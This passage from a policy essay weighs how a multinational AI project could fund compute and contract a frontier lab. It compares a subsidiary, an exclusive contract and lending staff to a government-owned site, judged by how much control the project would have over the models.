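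The economy also depends on private AI spending. Tooze (2026) points out in *Against historic normalization* that ending the Manhattan Project, by contrast, would not have caused a stock market crash. If governments diverted a large share of the industry's computers to a joint project, they could set off a crash that would make the project harder to pay for.

The comparison overstates the gap, because a lab's commitments also pay for serving customers, while the project would need only enough for training and testing. Forethought's nine founding countries together produce roughly $50 trillion a year, so an effort on the scale of Apollo would provide about $200 billion a year. That would pay for very large training runs if their legislatures kept approving the funding.

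The project may find it harder to get computers than money. Hallard notes that new chip orders take months or years to arrive, while a capable lab could repurpose an existing data center within weeks. Hiring a lab with leases already in place would give the project a working team and its machines together. This is one of the better reasons to contract a lab instead of building a new public one.

All of this assumes that investors keep funding the labs. Schneier and Sanders (2026) doubted that in August, after a fall in technology shares, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Frontier models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and are much alike, and free models follow a few months behind. If OpenAI and Anthropic failed, Schneier and Sanders would turn both into public agencies. The research side would become something like a national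 laboratory. The data centers would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated charges, like water or electricity suppliers. Staff would be paid as civil servants, and those who objected could leave.

Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, so investors have not rejected it. But Ehsan reports that the company warned in its November filing that growth may slow, so Schneier and Sanders could still be right about the markets. National laboratories are an odd model for the pay rule they propose, because nearly all of the laboratories use contractors, partly to avoid government pay scales. After a crash, a joint project could instead become the main customer of a lab that kept its own payroll. It would have to avoid what happens in Hallard's scenario, where a government rescues a lab, takes board seats and ends up absorbing it.

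### Could the lab keep selling?

Gibbons thinks the public release of models limits the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch does harm directly, but a released model does harm later, when individuals use it for their own attacks, and nothing equivalent happens with nuclear weapons. Gibbons still compares a chief executive who decides alone to release a powerful model to the American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

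Under Forethought's plan, a two-thirds vote would replace the chief executive's decision, but only for the project's model. The chief executive could still release a commercial model that was nearly as dangerous.

Stopping the lab's sales would weaken its ability to improve its models, which is what the project was paying for. In Hallard's account, customers gather around the best products, their use provides data for the next model, and the revenue pays for its computers. A lab with no public users would lose both that data and that revenue.

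Some foreign customers might leave. After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) suggested that buyers abroad might turn to homegrown models, though it said Europe had no real alternative. Anthropic's run rate kept rising through the summer and fall, so any losses were small. A permanent contract with an American-led project might worry foreign customers more than the June controls did, since those lasted only 18 days.

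The most workable compromise would keep AI that can automate AI research off the market and hold the lab's other models somewhat behind the project's. The right delay would be hard to choose. A year would ruin the lab's business, but three months might not give independent testers enough time to find a serious danger.

### Three forms

A lab could work for the project in three main forms. The table applies the control test to each, assuming the contract lets the client start and stop development of the project's model and acquire the result.

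| Form | What the company keeps | What it gives up | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate project subsidiary | Name, shareholders, board, products and most staff | The project's model, and perhaps the subsidiary when the contract ends | Passes for the project's model, fails for the parent's other models |
| Whole company under exclusive contract | Name, legal existence, staff and, on paper, its board and shareholders | Customers, products and freedom to choose its work | Passes for every model the company trains |
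| Staff lent to a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) site | Everything except the people it lends | Some of its best researchers, for months or permanently | Passes for the site's model, fails for the company's own models |

A subsidiary is the form OpenAI and Anthropic would be most likely to accept at today's prices. Anthropic could write its public benefit purpose into the subsidiary's charter, so the project team would keep part of the company's identity. But the parent would continue training its own models, and the project could not stop it. A subsidiary therefore works best alongside a limit on dangerous training that applies to every company, including the parent.

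**The exclusive contract** gives the project the most control and the company the least. The company could keep its board and name, but its only client would decide what it worked on. If the project had to compensate Anthropic's shareholders for the whole $1.7 trillion, paying them would take 17 years of an Apollo-sized budget of $100 billion a year. A market collapse would make the contract affordable, since shareholders in a failing lab might welcome a government client. Even then, a lab that lost the contract would have no other customers. The company's purpose might survive better than its business, because a company that mainly wanted to develop AI safely could do so inside the project.

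**Lending staff** has the oldest precedent, since DuPont lent engineers to Chicago before it agreed to build Hanford. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* similarly proposes that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind help build highly secure, government-owned data centers. Control would be simplest under this arrangement, because the weights would never have to leave the project's machines. Lending staff would be easiest for Alphabet because, like DuPont, it has other businesses.

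But the labs would decide whom to lend, and would want to keep their best people. Those they lent would arrive without their usual tools and colleagues, and would have to form a new team with people from rival companies. Meta's experience suggests that building such a team is hard even for an employer that can choose its researchers and pay them what they ask. The project might end up with full control of a worse model than the ones the labs were training for themselves.
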